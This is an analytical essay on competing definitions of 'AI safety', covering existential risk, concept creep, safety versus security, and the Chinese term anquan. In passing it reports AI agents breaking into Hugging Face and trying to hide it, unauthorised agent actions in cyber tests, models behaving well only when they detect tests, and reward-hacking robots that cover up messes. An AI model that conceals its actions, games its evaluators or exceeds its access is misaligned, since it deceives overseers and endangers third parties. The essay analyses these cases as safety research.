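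Garfinkel objects that engineers don't pick designs at random. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one open, but airliners fly with all of them closed because manufacturers have strong reasons to design them that way. AI developers also have strong reasons to avoid building systems that seek power, and if progress is gradual, they can correct this tendency while the systems are still weak.

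This works only if developers can see the fault. Anyone on board can see an open window, but a model may behave well whenever it detects a test, and models are increasingly able to detect tests. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face failed to keep the break-in secret. Garfinkel can therefore fairly say, for now, that developers sometimes catch dangerous behaviour early, though nobody knows how much they miss.

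### No second chance

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology *prepotent* if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people couldn't stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. Such a technology would not have to be smarter than people at everything, just as a virus can kill a large animal simply by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

An unstoppable change to the planet could kill everyone without anybody intending it. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Critch and Krueger therefore think that most large changes to the planet would make it uninhabitable for people if they went far enough. They accept that very careful developers might be able to keep the changes caused by an AI technology within limits that people can survive.

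Critics expect that people would see smaller failures before reaching this point and have a chance to respond. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, argues that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first, and a study by the research group AI Impacts found that sudden leaps in technology have historically been rare.

Christiano does not take this as proof of safety, and has described how people could gradually lose control. In his scenario, AI systems run companies and police forces and pursue targets, such as fewer reported crimes, that over time diverge from what people want, such as less crime. The systems slowly gain influence over the future, without anyone seeing a clear moment to stop them.

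The 2026 break-in is the kind of warning the critics expect. It was serious, but people found out and could respond. It provides little evidence about systems that people couldn't stop, and no experiment could safely provide much more. Of the three claims, irreversibility therefore depends most on argument rather than observation.

### Unsafe before anyone is hurt

Engineers often call a system unsafe even when it has never hurt anyone. A pressure vessel without a relief valve, for example, is unsafe before it bursts. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf notes that engineers assess risk from hazards rather than accidents, partly because the connection between a particular failure and an accident is often unclear.

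The engineers also have a record of other vessels that burst. Waymo's cars have had enough crashes for researchers to calculate a rate and compare it with that of human drivers. Nobody can calculate such a rate for human extinction, because it has never happened and would leave no one to study it. Wiener saw a similar problem with machines that might learn to fight a nuclear war. Enough real wars to train them properly "would probably see humanity already wiped out". Programmers would have to use war games instead, and a machine could win such a game on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend.

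A long record of harmless behaviour is weak evidence that a system is safe if the system is becoming more powerful. *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering* gives the example of an AGI trained to produce smiling faces. The AGI might behave harmlessly at first only because it hasn't yet found a more extreme way to produce them.

Critch shows how reliable an operation with AI must be if any failure could cause extinction. If people perform the operation a million times, they must be about 99.99994% sure that each one will be safe to be just 55% sure that all of them will be. That allows a failure rate of roughly 6 in 10 million. By the usual statistical methods, they would need about five million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions of later use, which keep changing.

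Some researchers conclude that safety requires perfection. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) wrote that the goal of cybersecurity is to reduce the number of successful attacks, while the goal of AI safety is to have none. Yampolskiy also considers the second goal unachievable, which would mean that no advanced system could ever count as safe.

At the other extreme, Soares, following Yudkowsky, counts an AGI as safe if releasing it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A billion people is about an eighth of the world's population, so an AGI at this limit would give the average person at least a 1 in 16 chance of being killed. That is roughly 600 times the yearly risk of death that Britain's workplace safety regulator suggests as a limit for members of the public.

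Soares does not regard even odds of disaster as acceptable, but sets the bar that low because he expects current methods to lead to near-certain disaster. He also thinks that anyone who could reach even odds could probably reduce the risk much further without great difficulty. The AGI must also be powerful enough to help end the period of danger, since a system too weak to do anything important would be safe but useless. Soares prefers "alignment" to "safety", partly because "safety" can suggest that people should never take risks.

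The claim that the rest would be easy is the weakest part of this reasoning. Soares compares an AGI to a randomised circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Engineers can usually improve such a circuit, for example by running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer, but nobody can do that with a deployment that may kill a billion people the first time.

Far smaller risks would also be intolerable by the ordinary standards of safety engineering. Burden et al. cite an assessment that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. If that catastrophe killed everyone, each person's average risk of dying from it would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit. Someone who accepts that estimate can call advanced AI unsafe without a special definition of safety.

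### Whether alignment is part of safety

Soares prefers the word "alignment", but Khlaaf argues that alignment is neither sufficient for safety nor a subset of it. The security company Trail of Bits published Khlaaf's paper on 7 March 2023, although a later preprint copy can make it look like a work from 2026. The paper's examples of general-purpose models include GPT-3 and Bard, which came before today's autonomous agents.

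Khlaaf treats alignment as one kind of *system requirement*, a statement of what a system should do to meet people's needs. A driverless car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would forbid it to cross into a lane if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still violate the second by forcing the driver behind to brake hard.

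This part of Khlaaf's argument is convincing. A system that shares all human values, including the wish not to crash, can still cause a crash through ignorance or a faulty sensor. So it would not be enough for a developer to reply that true alignment includes all those values. Critch distinguishes systems that *try* to do what people want from systems that *succeed*, and preventing the crash requires success.

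Critch reaches a similar conclusion about existential safety, because most alignment research concerns one person and one AI system, while the world will contain many of both. For example, two armies' AI systems could each serve their own commanders faithfully and still escalate a border clash faster than anyone could stop it.

The cleaning robot of Amodei and colleagues can illustrate all four combinations of alignment and physical safety.

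| | Physically safe | Physically unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The robot mops the office as its designers intended and keeps water away from the sockets. | The robot tries a new way of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket. |
| **Misaligned** | The robot covers up messes so that it can't see them and still collects its reward. | The robot gets a reward only for moving a box, and shorts out a socket on the way. |

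The example of the robot that covers up messes supports the other half of Khlaaf's claim. Its designers have failed to align it, but the result is only a dirty office. Since some failures of alignment endanger nobody, alignment can't be a subset of physical safety.

A more capable agent might not stay in that cell of the table for long, because an agent that hides evidence to protect its reward could also hide evidence of something worse or interfere with its inspectors. If the argument about unintended goals is even partly right, misalignment in a powerful agent is a possible source of serious harm. Engineers ordinarily call such a source a hazard, and reducing it is safety work.

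So Khlaaf is right that neither concept contains the other, but the two overlap more as systems become more capable. Engineers can make a spam filter physically safe without a theory of human values. For an agent that can break into other companies' computers, though, alignment belongs in the safety assessment as a design change, the kind of measure engineers try first. They would still add guards, such as limits on the agent's access and a way to shut it down, in case alignment failed.

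## Wider uses: social harm, mental wellbeing and security

Physical and existential safety both concern harms to life and health, from a broken wrist to human extinction. Many people also call an AI system unsafe if it discriminates against job applicants, spreads false news or leaves its users lonelier. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, use an idea from psychology to explain how the word "safety" came to cover so much.

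### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* in 2016 for the tendency of words about harm to broaden over time. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The word has since spread outward to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating a stranger online, which Haslam calls *horizontal* creep. It has also spread downward to milder behaviour, such as single or unintended incidents, which he calls *vertical* creep.

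To show that the meaning of "safety" has crept, Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They chose it because AI safety researchers already borrow many of that field's methods, because standards such as IEC 61508 use it, and because people in the field largely agree on it. The definition covers trauma and other severe psychological damage as well as physical injury. Safety researchers also study mental overload, for example in pilots whose cockpit displays show too much at once.

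Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep in the addition of existential risk and systemic injustice to the baseline. Systemic injustice is unfairness that social structures keep reproducing. For instance, a hiring system that learned from biased records may reject qualified women for years without injuring anyone. The UK's AI Safety Institute still counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety.

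Fearnley and Habli's main example of vertical creep is emotional wellbeing. Some researchers want safety tests for language models to cover offensive language or effects on users' moods. Fearnley and Habli think concern for vulnerable people drives much of this change, since a conversation that hardly affects most users might harm someone with depression. Toy safety standards already make a similar allowance for children.

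Some of their evidence for vertical creep is weak. They cite a study in which more than 34.4% of participants deteriorated mentally after talking to chatbots that play characters, but the participants were simulated users. They also quote the EU AI Act as banning certain manipulative systems that cause "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the 2021 draft. The final Act requires "significant harm", a higher threshold. The proposed tests are better evidence because they show researchers using "safety" for milder harms, regardless of how chatbots affect people's moods.

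Fearnley and Habli describe benefits and drawbacks of the spread without saying whether it is good or bad overall. Developers who look for more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how one risk makes another worse. A broader concept also gives developers a reason to state in a safety case which harms they considered, how far they reduced each one, and for whom. But the spread has set factions within the field against each other, and a word that covers everything gives engineers little guidance. It can also encourage *safetywashing*, in which a company presents general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

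A broader definition of "safety" probably doesn't improve safety cases. Developers who want to be clear can list specific harms under any definition, and a broad one makes it easier for others to be vague.

### Existential risk as a separate tradition

In Fearnley and Habli's account of creep, the meaning of "safety" began with engineers and later stretched to include existential risk. The meaning also widened in the field called "AI safety", but in the opposite order. That field grew out of worries about superintelligence, as Lin, Sun and Shroff also find in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, and later took in ordinary accidents and criminal misuse.

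Fearnley and Habli partly anticipate this objection, explaining in a footnote that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. But two groups can use a word differently without either having changed its meaning. A better test would compare how the same group used the word in, say, 2005 and 2025, but nearly all the texts about AI that Fearnley and Habli quote date from 2020 or later.

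The traditions share some ground. Yampolskiy and Fox deliberately borrowed the phrase "safety engineering", and extinction would count as harm under the engineers' baseline because it would kill people. Fearnley and Habli call existential risk a new kind of harm partly because it includes the loss of human agency. If AI systems kept everyone alive and healthy but permanently took over every important decision, an engineer using the baseline would find no harm to health, property or the environment, while an existential safety researcher would call it a catastrophe. This loss of agency is the only part of existential risk that is a new kind of harm. The history suggests that existential safety developed separately and then adopted an engineering word, along with some of its meaning.

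Concept creep better describes what happened with discrimination, though Wang would probably dispute even that. Wang describes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination, as drawing on conventional safety science. The Blueprint's methods, such as testing before release and independent audits, have counterparts in safety engineering, but its list of harms is wider than the ISO/IEC definition of harm, which doesn't mention unequal treatment.

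### The case for including social harms

In July 2023 the British government was preparing its AI safety summit and had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. In the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) objected to the direction AI safety was taking. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint. They pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from existing products.

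Lazar and Nelson argued that unrestrained companies and others use digital technology to gain wealth and power, harming human rights, social justice and democracy. They concluded that any effort to make AI safe must also protect these values. They called for a *sociotechnical* approach, which Lazar describes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as placing a system's risks in the context of the social systems around it.

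This argument combines a claim about how to study safety with a claim about which harms count as safety failures. Safety engineers would accept much of the first claim. Habli, for example, holds that the safety of a diagnostic tool depends partly on how the hospital uses it. But the second claim doesn't follow from the first. An investigator could study a factory's machines, managers and pay incentives together and still count only injuries as safety failures. To include injustice, Lazar and Nelson need their further premise that safety should also protect rights and democracy.

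The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also asked the government for an "expansive" definition in 2023. Fearnley and Habli summarise its four types of harm. Accidental harms include self-driving car crashes and discriminatory hiring algorithms. Misuse includes spreading misinformation, and structural harms include the erosion of democratic institutions. Upstream harms arise earlier in the supply chain, for example when a company mistreats the workers who prepare its training data. These stretch the concept of safety furthest, because no test of the finished model could reveal them.

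The summit took place that November, and 28 countries signed its declaration. The philosopher John Tasioulas said that the declaration stretched safety beyond catastrophe and "threats to life and limb" to human rights and the UN's development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli quote this as a complaint that the term is overloaded. The full comment, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), is more ambivalent. Tasioulas hoped that the broader meaning was an admission that a focus on existential risk had been too restrictive, but he also wondered whether "safety" was just a politically neutral word that rival factions could agree on.

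On the same page, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised the summit for defining safety too *narrowly*, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. He and Tasioulas can both be right, because a government can sign a broad statement about safety and still fund a narrow programme. Tasioulas was describing the declaration's wording, while Mittelstadt objected to the decision to concentrate on the most advanced models, which left out a decade of research on the harms of existing systems.

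Kamala Harris used the broad meaning of "safety" in a speech that coincided with the summit. She asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, quotes the speech in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, but is uneasy that even a speech about present harms tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

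The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli also quote, compares this broad use to requiring the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, to also prevent discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't justify neglecting discrimination, which American workers can report to another agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Lazar and Nelson feared that in AI the money was going to whatever people called "safety". If so, leaving a harm out of the definition could mean that nobody worked on it.

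### Accidents and attacks

Another neighbouring concept is security, which covers threats such as criminals and spies. Lin, Sun and Shroff distinguish it from safety by whether the harm is intended, using the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text. If Bob's own calculation gives a different number, he knows that something went wrong. An attacker may do the same damage deliberately, but can also calculate a new checksum to match the altered message. To let Bob detect tampering, Alice needs to add a code that depends on a secret key they share.

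They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" to individuals, environments or institutions, and AI security as its resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian in a sudden downpour has a safety problem, while one whose brakes a hacker can disable has a security problem. If the hacker causes a crash, the car has both.

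*Not All anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) gives a subtler example. A carmaker argues in its safety case that it has dealt with every dangerous situation it identified. An attacker then gets past the check on the car's software updates and installs a version that changes how readily the car recognises objects. This security breach also undermines the safety case, because its evidence was about the original software. Engineers who only recheck their list of hazards may miss the problem. They also need to ask who might attack the car and how the car verifies updates.

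Safety measures can also create openings for attackers. Zhao mentions emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic connections, which help engineers fix a dangerous machine but could let an intruder in. Some specialists recommend that safety and security teams keep their own methods but exchange information at fixed points, because each team may change something the other relies on.

Lin, Sun and Shroff call safety "survival-centric", yet they count biased decisions and factual errors by chatbots as safety problems, though most of these threaten nobody's survival. Criminal misuse is harder to classify under their definitions. If someone openly asks a chatbot for malicious software and the chatbot supplies it, the user intends the harm, so it isn't an unintended outcome. But the user hasn't attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations either. Lin, Sun and Shroff treat deliberate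 misuse as a security matter, although their formal definition of security covers only attacks on the system itself.

Zhao also reports that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby distinguish safety from security differently. For them, safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Zhao warns that this isn't a complete definition. Read literally, it gives a different result from the test of intention in two of these four cases.

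| Event | Sorted by intention | Sorted by direction of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A car misjudges heavy rain and hits a cyclist | Safety | Safety |
| A hacker corrupts a model's training data | Security | Security |
| A criminal gets a chatbot to write malicious software | Security | Safety |
| Noise on a line corrupts a message | Safety | Security |

AI agents raise a further difficulty because they can behave like intruders when no person has told them to. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in controlled cyber tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government renamed from the AI Safety Institute in 2025, reported them that August. The tests caused no known harm. No malicious person was involved, so judged by human intention these were safety failures, yet the natural remedies include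 access controls and other security measures. In the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, OpenAI lost control of its own agents, which is a safety failure, while Hugging Face suffered an intrusion and had good reason to treat it as a security breach.

### Languages with one word for both

Many languages use the same word for safety and security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes English as one of the few languages that distinguish them, and notes that Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both. German *Sicherheit* also covers both. French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but aviation specialists use *sûreté* for protection against attacks, while nuclear engineers use it for protection against accidents.

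Speakers of these languages usually add a word to distinguish the two meanings. German engineers call functional safety *funktionale Sicherheit* and information security *Informationssicherheit*. Chinese standards use *gongneng anquan* ("functional anquan") for functional safety and *wangluo anquan* ("network anquan") for cybersecurity. This works because "functional" and "network" each indicate an established field. "AI" only names the technology, so *AI anquan* and the German *KI-Sicherheit* could mean either safety or security.

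The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security". The 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses both words in its English text. It describes the dangers as "AI safety risks" but calls for equal emphasis on "development and security". The Chinese text has *anquan* in both places. The word also appears in the committee's name, where the usual English translation is "cybersecurity".

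The committee released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). In China National Radio's *What Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), a Chinese internet regulation official calls for regular tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak model safeguards. An English speaker would probably call the back doors a security problem and might call weak safeguards either a safety or a security problem.

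The framework's scope is also wider than either English word suggests. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that version 2.0 includes both the Communist Party's long-standing concern with controlling information and newer worries about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in the framework's title may expect it to cover loss of control but not political censorship.

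Translating official slogans causes similar trouble. People's Daily's *Building a Safe and Controllable AI Development System* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for AI to be *anquan kekong*, which can naturally be translated as "safe and controllable", at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. Caixin's *Refining the Rules of AI* (2026), an opinion piece about the conference, apparently translates the same phrase as "controllable security". Someone who read only the Caixin version could think Xi was talking about cyberattacks.

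Chinese writers also disagree about what *AI anquan* should mean. In June 2026, the financial news outlet Yicai ran an editorial arguing that the AI era needed a new definition of *anquan*, and that whichever country defined it most clearly would gain control over AI's development. Yicai attempted a definition that September in *Defining AI Anquan Scientifically* (2026), which separates the fear that AI will escape control from the fear that it will disrupt daily life, and argues that each needs its own policies. It mainly discusses the second fear, including who is responsible when a personal AI agent causes a dispute and who owns the data people give it.

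The editorial often uses the related term *anquan gan*, which means a feeling of security. This wording makes it easier to dismiss concerns about loss of control, which the editorial compares to early anxiety about steam engines and cars. But people can feel secure around a dangerous machine, and the fear of steam engines was well founded, because boilers exploded and killed people. Engineers made them safer through inspection and stricter design rules. Yicai also uses *AI anquan* in more than one sense. Five days before the September editorial, it published an article that used the term for a growing market in cybersecurity.

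Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security. Chinese diplomats already use *anbao* for arrangements to protect staff and companies abroad. Zhao would leave the fixed names of laws and standards alone and introduce the new term in research papers, textbooks and engineering documents. Zhao answers the objection that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term by pointing out that "firewall" and "sandbox" didn't either.

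Zhao argues that the shared word makes reviewers less likely to ask about attacks, as with the tampered car update. This is plausible, but Zhao offers no cases in which Chinese engineers missed an attack for this reason, and engineers who speak English also overlook security problems. The proposal would also remove only part of the ambiguity. Even if *anbao* were used for security, *AI anquan* could still refer to a faulty robot arm, a biased hiring system or a superintelligence that nobody can stop, just as "AI safety" can in English.

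## Arguments for one concept of AI safety or several

Usage alone can't settle how much "AI safety" ought to cover, so the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They use *conceptual engineering*, which means working out what a concept is for and then looking for the version that best serves those purposes. They want to improve the concept that marks out AI safety as a field of research. They think this matters because a field's boundaries influence which papers its members read, who gets funding and which experts governments consult.

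### Three ways to define the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the term *Safety Conception* for the view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They expect many researchers to agree with this definition on seeing it, but find that the field often uses a narrower one.

The *Catastrophic Conception* limits AI safety, entirely or mainly, to large-scale harm from future systems. It appears in how some research organisations describe their work and in the interchangeable use of "AI safety" and "AGI safety". The *Engineering Conception* treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so a project counts as AI safety only to the extent that it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

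The table applies the three conceptions to four kinds of research.

| Research | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring racial bias in a chatbot | Included | Excluded | Included if it uses engineering methods |
| Testing whether altered road signs fool a driverless car | Included | Excluded, unless tied to future catastrophes | Included |
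| Arguing philosophically that AI agents would seek power | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Designing AI tools for new forms of political representation | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a good concept of AI safety should both explain why the field's central projects belong together and help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

They argue that the Catastrophic Conception fails the first test because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for examining a model's internal workings, for example, apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model also produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing them. The Engineering Conception fails because it leaves out Bostrom's argument about why an AI might seek resources, as well as proposals to license models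 by the computing power used to train them. A concept broader than the Safety Conception would have the opposite fault of including projects with no common aim.

For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one for each conception. In the first, funders choose projects and governments choose advisers purely by how much they are likely to reduce harm. In the second, work on present or smaller harms automatically gets a lower priority. In the third, work that isn't engineering automatically gets a lower priority, including theoretical work on autonomous agents, whose dangers have no counterpart in traditional safety engineering. They expect both restrictions to make the community less effective.

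They also expect the Catastrophic Conception to exclude people unfairly. If two teams ran the same experiment on an existing model, only the team that claimed its results applied to future systems would count as doing AI safety. And a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules that would affect it now.

The Safety Conception still leaves out much research on the ethics of AI. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system that makes no more mistakes than its staff did, but no law authorises the office to use it. Whether the office may use it is a question of legitimacy, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave to other fields. If the system wrongly refuses someone's claim, research on preventing further wrong refusals is AI safety, but what the office owes that person is a question of justice. They also exclude work on using AI to help people flourish and work that values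 transparency for its own sake, though a project with several aims can belong to several fields.

### Problems with the two tests

Both tests favour a broad concept from the start. The first is to find what unites the research that people already call AI safety, but someone who thinks the name covers two separate fields would see no need to unite them. The second measures success by the total harm from AI, and reducing that harm is the Safety Conception's own goal. The second test's bias is less of a problem, because extinction would also count as a harm, so people who worry about it have little reason to object.

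The comparison of the three communities is less convincing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that the first community can rank projects by how much harm they would prevent, but a broad definition doesn't give anyone that ability. A funder would still have to compare a project that makes hiring software fairer next year with one that might slightly reduce the risk of extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that leading experts disagree so widely about that risk that some must be fundamentally wrong.

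Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that research on catastrophe would lose out. They argue that it would lose only its automatic priority and would keep its funding if it reduced harm more than the alternatives, though they suspect it wouldn't. This is a good reply if funders judge projects well, but they may prefer to address harms with visible victims. Setting aside some money for rare disasters is a sensible precaution against that preference.

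Their practical recommendations also go further than a single concept of safety requires. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences and in the same journals, and they want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Medicine has one broad aim, yet hospitals have separate departments for heart disease and infections. AI safety could likewise be one field with specialised teams, as long as the teams learn from each other.

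*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives a good example of why AI safety should include some problems usually treated as ethics. Several studies have found that tools meant to make language models safer, such as hate-speech filters, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these findings as ethics rather than safety. But safety engineers have to check that a remedy doesn't create a new danger, so checking whom a hate-speech filter silences is part of making the filter safe.

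### Attention and money

Critics of existential safety often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) describes three online experiments that tested this idea on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or benefits. Reading about catastrophic risk made people more worried about it, but they still worried more about present problems such as bias and job losses.

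The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as a refutation of the distraction claim. The result does count against the claim about public opinion. But even if people worry about both kinds of risk, the two can still compete for funding, because a grant spent on one can't be spent on the other.

Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians and companies had done, and also found little sign of distraction. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm. They acknowledge some trade-offs, since removing biased text from training data might do little to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, though the California example is public record.

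The evidence from research papers is more mixed. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the share on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, so safety research doesn't seem to have displaced ethics research overall. At the general machine learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2%.

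The growth of safety research also brought little attention to the harms that ethics researchers study. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of this gap follows from the study's design, because Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, based on the one AI companies use, and classified most work on social bias as ethics. They therefore also examined 254 papers that focused on race, regardless of how they were classified, and found that only 3 described racial harm as a safety problem.

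A broader label could make such papers eligible for safety funding, though nobody has shown that they would receive any. The study does support Harding and Kirk-Giannini on their first test. Even under the narrow definition, only 28 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most were about understanding models, attacking them or training them to behave as intended. The count probably understates the interest in catastrophe, because it leaves out company reports and online forums, and because concern about catastrophe may have motivated some of the other papers.

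People who want separate labels worry that a broad one hides differences between problems. For example, a bank can check its lending software against thousands of past loans, but there is no such record for extinction. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's view that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Albergotti also worries that work against bioweapons could lose support if people associate it with arguments about the ethnicity of people in AI-generated images.

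David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 paper on existential safety with Critch, recalls in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that researchers worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He says they hoped to gain legitimacy by including ordinary problems such as car crashes, and that this partly worked. Later, the Trump administration and technology companies associated "AI safety" with "wokeness" and used that association to dismiss worries about both extinction and unemployment.

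A broad label doesn't have to hide differences, though. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared test in which a model must both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat different groups fairly. If a model has to pass both parts, its developer can't make up for biased answers with strong safeguards.

### Whether irreversibility marks a real boundary

Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, because they see no sharp boundary between catastrophic and smaller harms. The permanent loss of democracy, for example, could be a larger version of the political manipulation that researchers already study. Silva and Oduro argue that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. *Democratising Risk* objects to defining existential risk by how much future value would be lost, because people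 disagree about what is valuable and such definitions build in one group's ethics.

Swoboda and colleagues avoid the problem of value by defining existential risk as the risk of human extinction. One reason they give for treating it differently from other dangers is that, if a superintelligence could cause extinction, humanity would probably have only one chance to respond correctly.

Smaller harms can be irreversible too, but when a patient dies after a wrong diagnosis, other people can investigate the death and protect the next patient. Engineers have made aircraft safer in much the same way. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, which is a good reason to use different methods for existential safety. Whether existential safety should get more money also depends on how likely the disaster is and whether research can prevent it.

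Irreversibility doesn't support the Catastrophic Conception, however, because a country can recover from many catastrophes and learn from them. Even after a cyberattack that met SB 1047's definition of critical harm, engineers could study the attack and repair the weakness behind it. Permanent loss of control would be irreversible even if everyone survived, so a definition limited to extinction is too narrow for this purpose. It makes the most sense to draw the boundary around existential safety.

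One argument is that anyone who uses "safety" to mean only that an AI won't cause extinction should say "existential safety" in full, because other people would otherwise rightly feel misled. A participant in *Don't call it AI alignment*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a developer who calls an AI "safe" in this sense although it kills people every day.

### Sharing, splitting or replacing the word

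In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reach a conclusion close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's by reviewing published research. They narrowed 2,783 papers to 383 and sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards. The smallest group also included the few papers directly about existential risk.

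Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that a narrow definition of AI safety would exclude researchers with other motives and mislead the public. It could also turn people who doubt the risk of extinction against safety measures in general. They want AI safety to continue the tradition of fields such as aviation safety, while still covering existential risk.

*AI Safety for Everyone* bases its case on evidence that depends partly on how it searched for papers. It looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which favours papers on coping with noisy data, although it then removed papers that showed no clear concern for safe AI. Silva and Oduro put most robustness research in a separate category and got a very different picture of the field. The search for *AI Safety for Everyone* also ended in November 2023, and about 85% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count appeared in the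 next two years. In any case, a survey of what researchers do can't settle what the label should cover.

Wang thinks people can work together without agreeing on a definition of AI safety. Wang calls AI safety a *boundary object*, something different communities can share while each understands it in its own way. One example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used "safety" for concerns ranging from civil rights to biosecurity. People with different priorities could find something in it to support.

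Wang also sees a danger in this. American export limits on advanced chips are mostly about competition with China, but people can also present them as a safety measure, which makes it easier to overlook the possibility that rising tension between the two countries increases existential risk. Wang therefore wants people to keep debating what safety means and whom it protects. A shared word can help a coalition form, but its members will eventually have to choose between their aims when they write budgets or rules.

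Some members of effective altruism, a movement that has strongly influenced research on existential risk, want to stop using "safety" for every restriction on chatbots. Most people would probably agree that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make poison from household products, but far fewer would want to stop it from joking about religious figures. If both rules count as "safety", people who support the first may unintentionally help a company or government impose the second.

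Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested to Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should simply talk about deepfakes. This works well for harms that people can already name, but it is less useful for a research field, which also needs to look for harms that nobody has noticed yet.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng would replace the term "AI safety" with "responsible AI" because the latter draws attention to how people apply the technology. Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it for a purpose. A badly built aeroplane, by contrast, is dangerous even with a skilled pilot.

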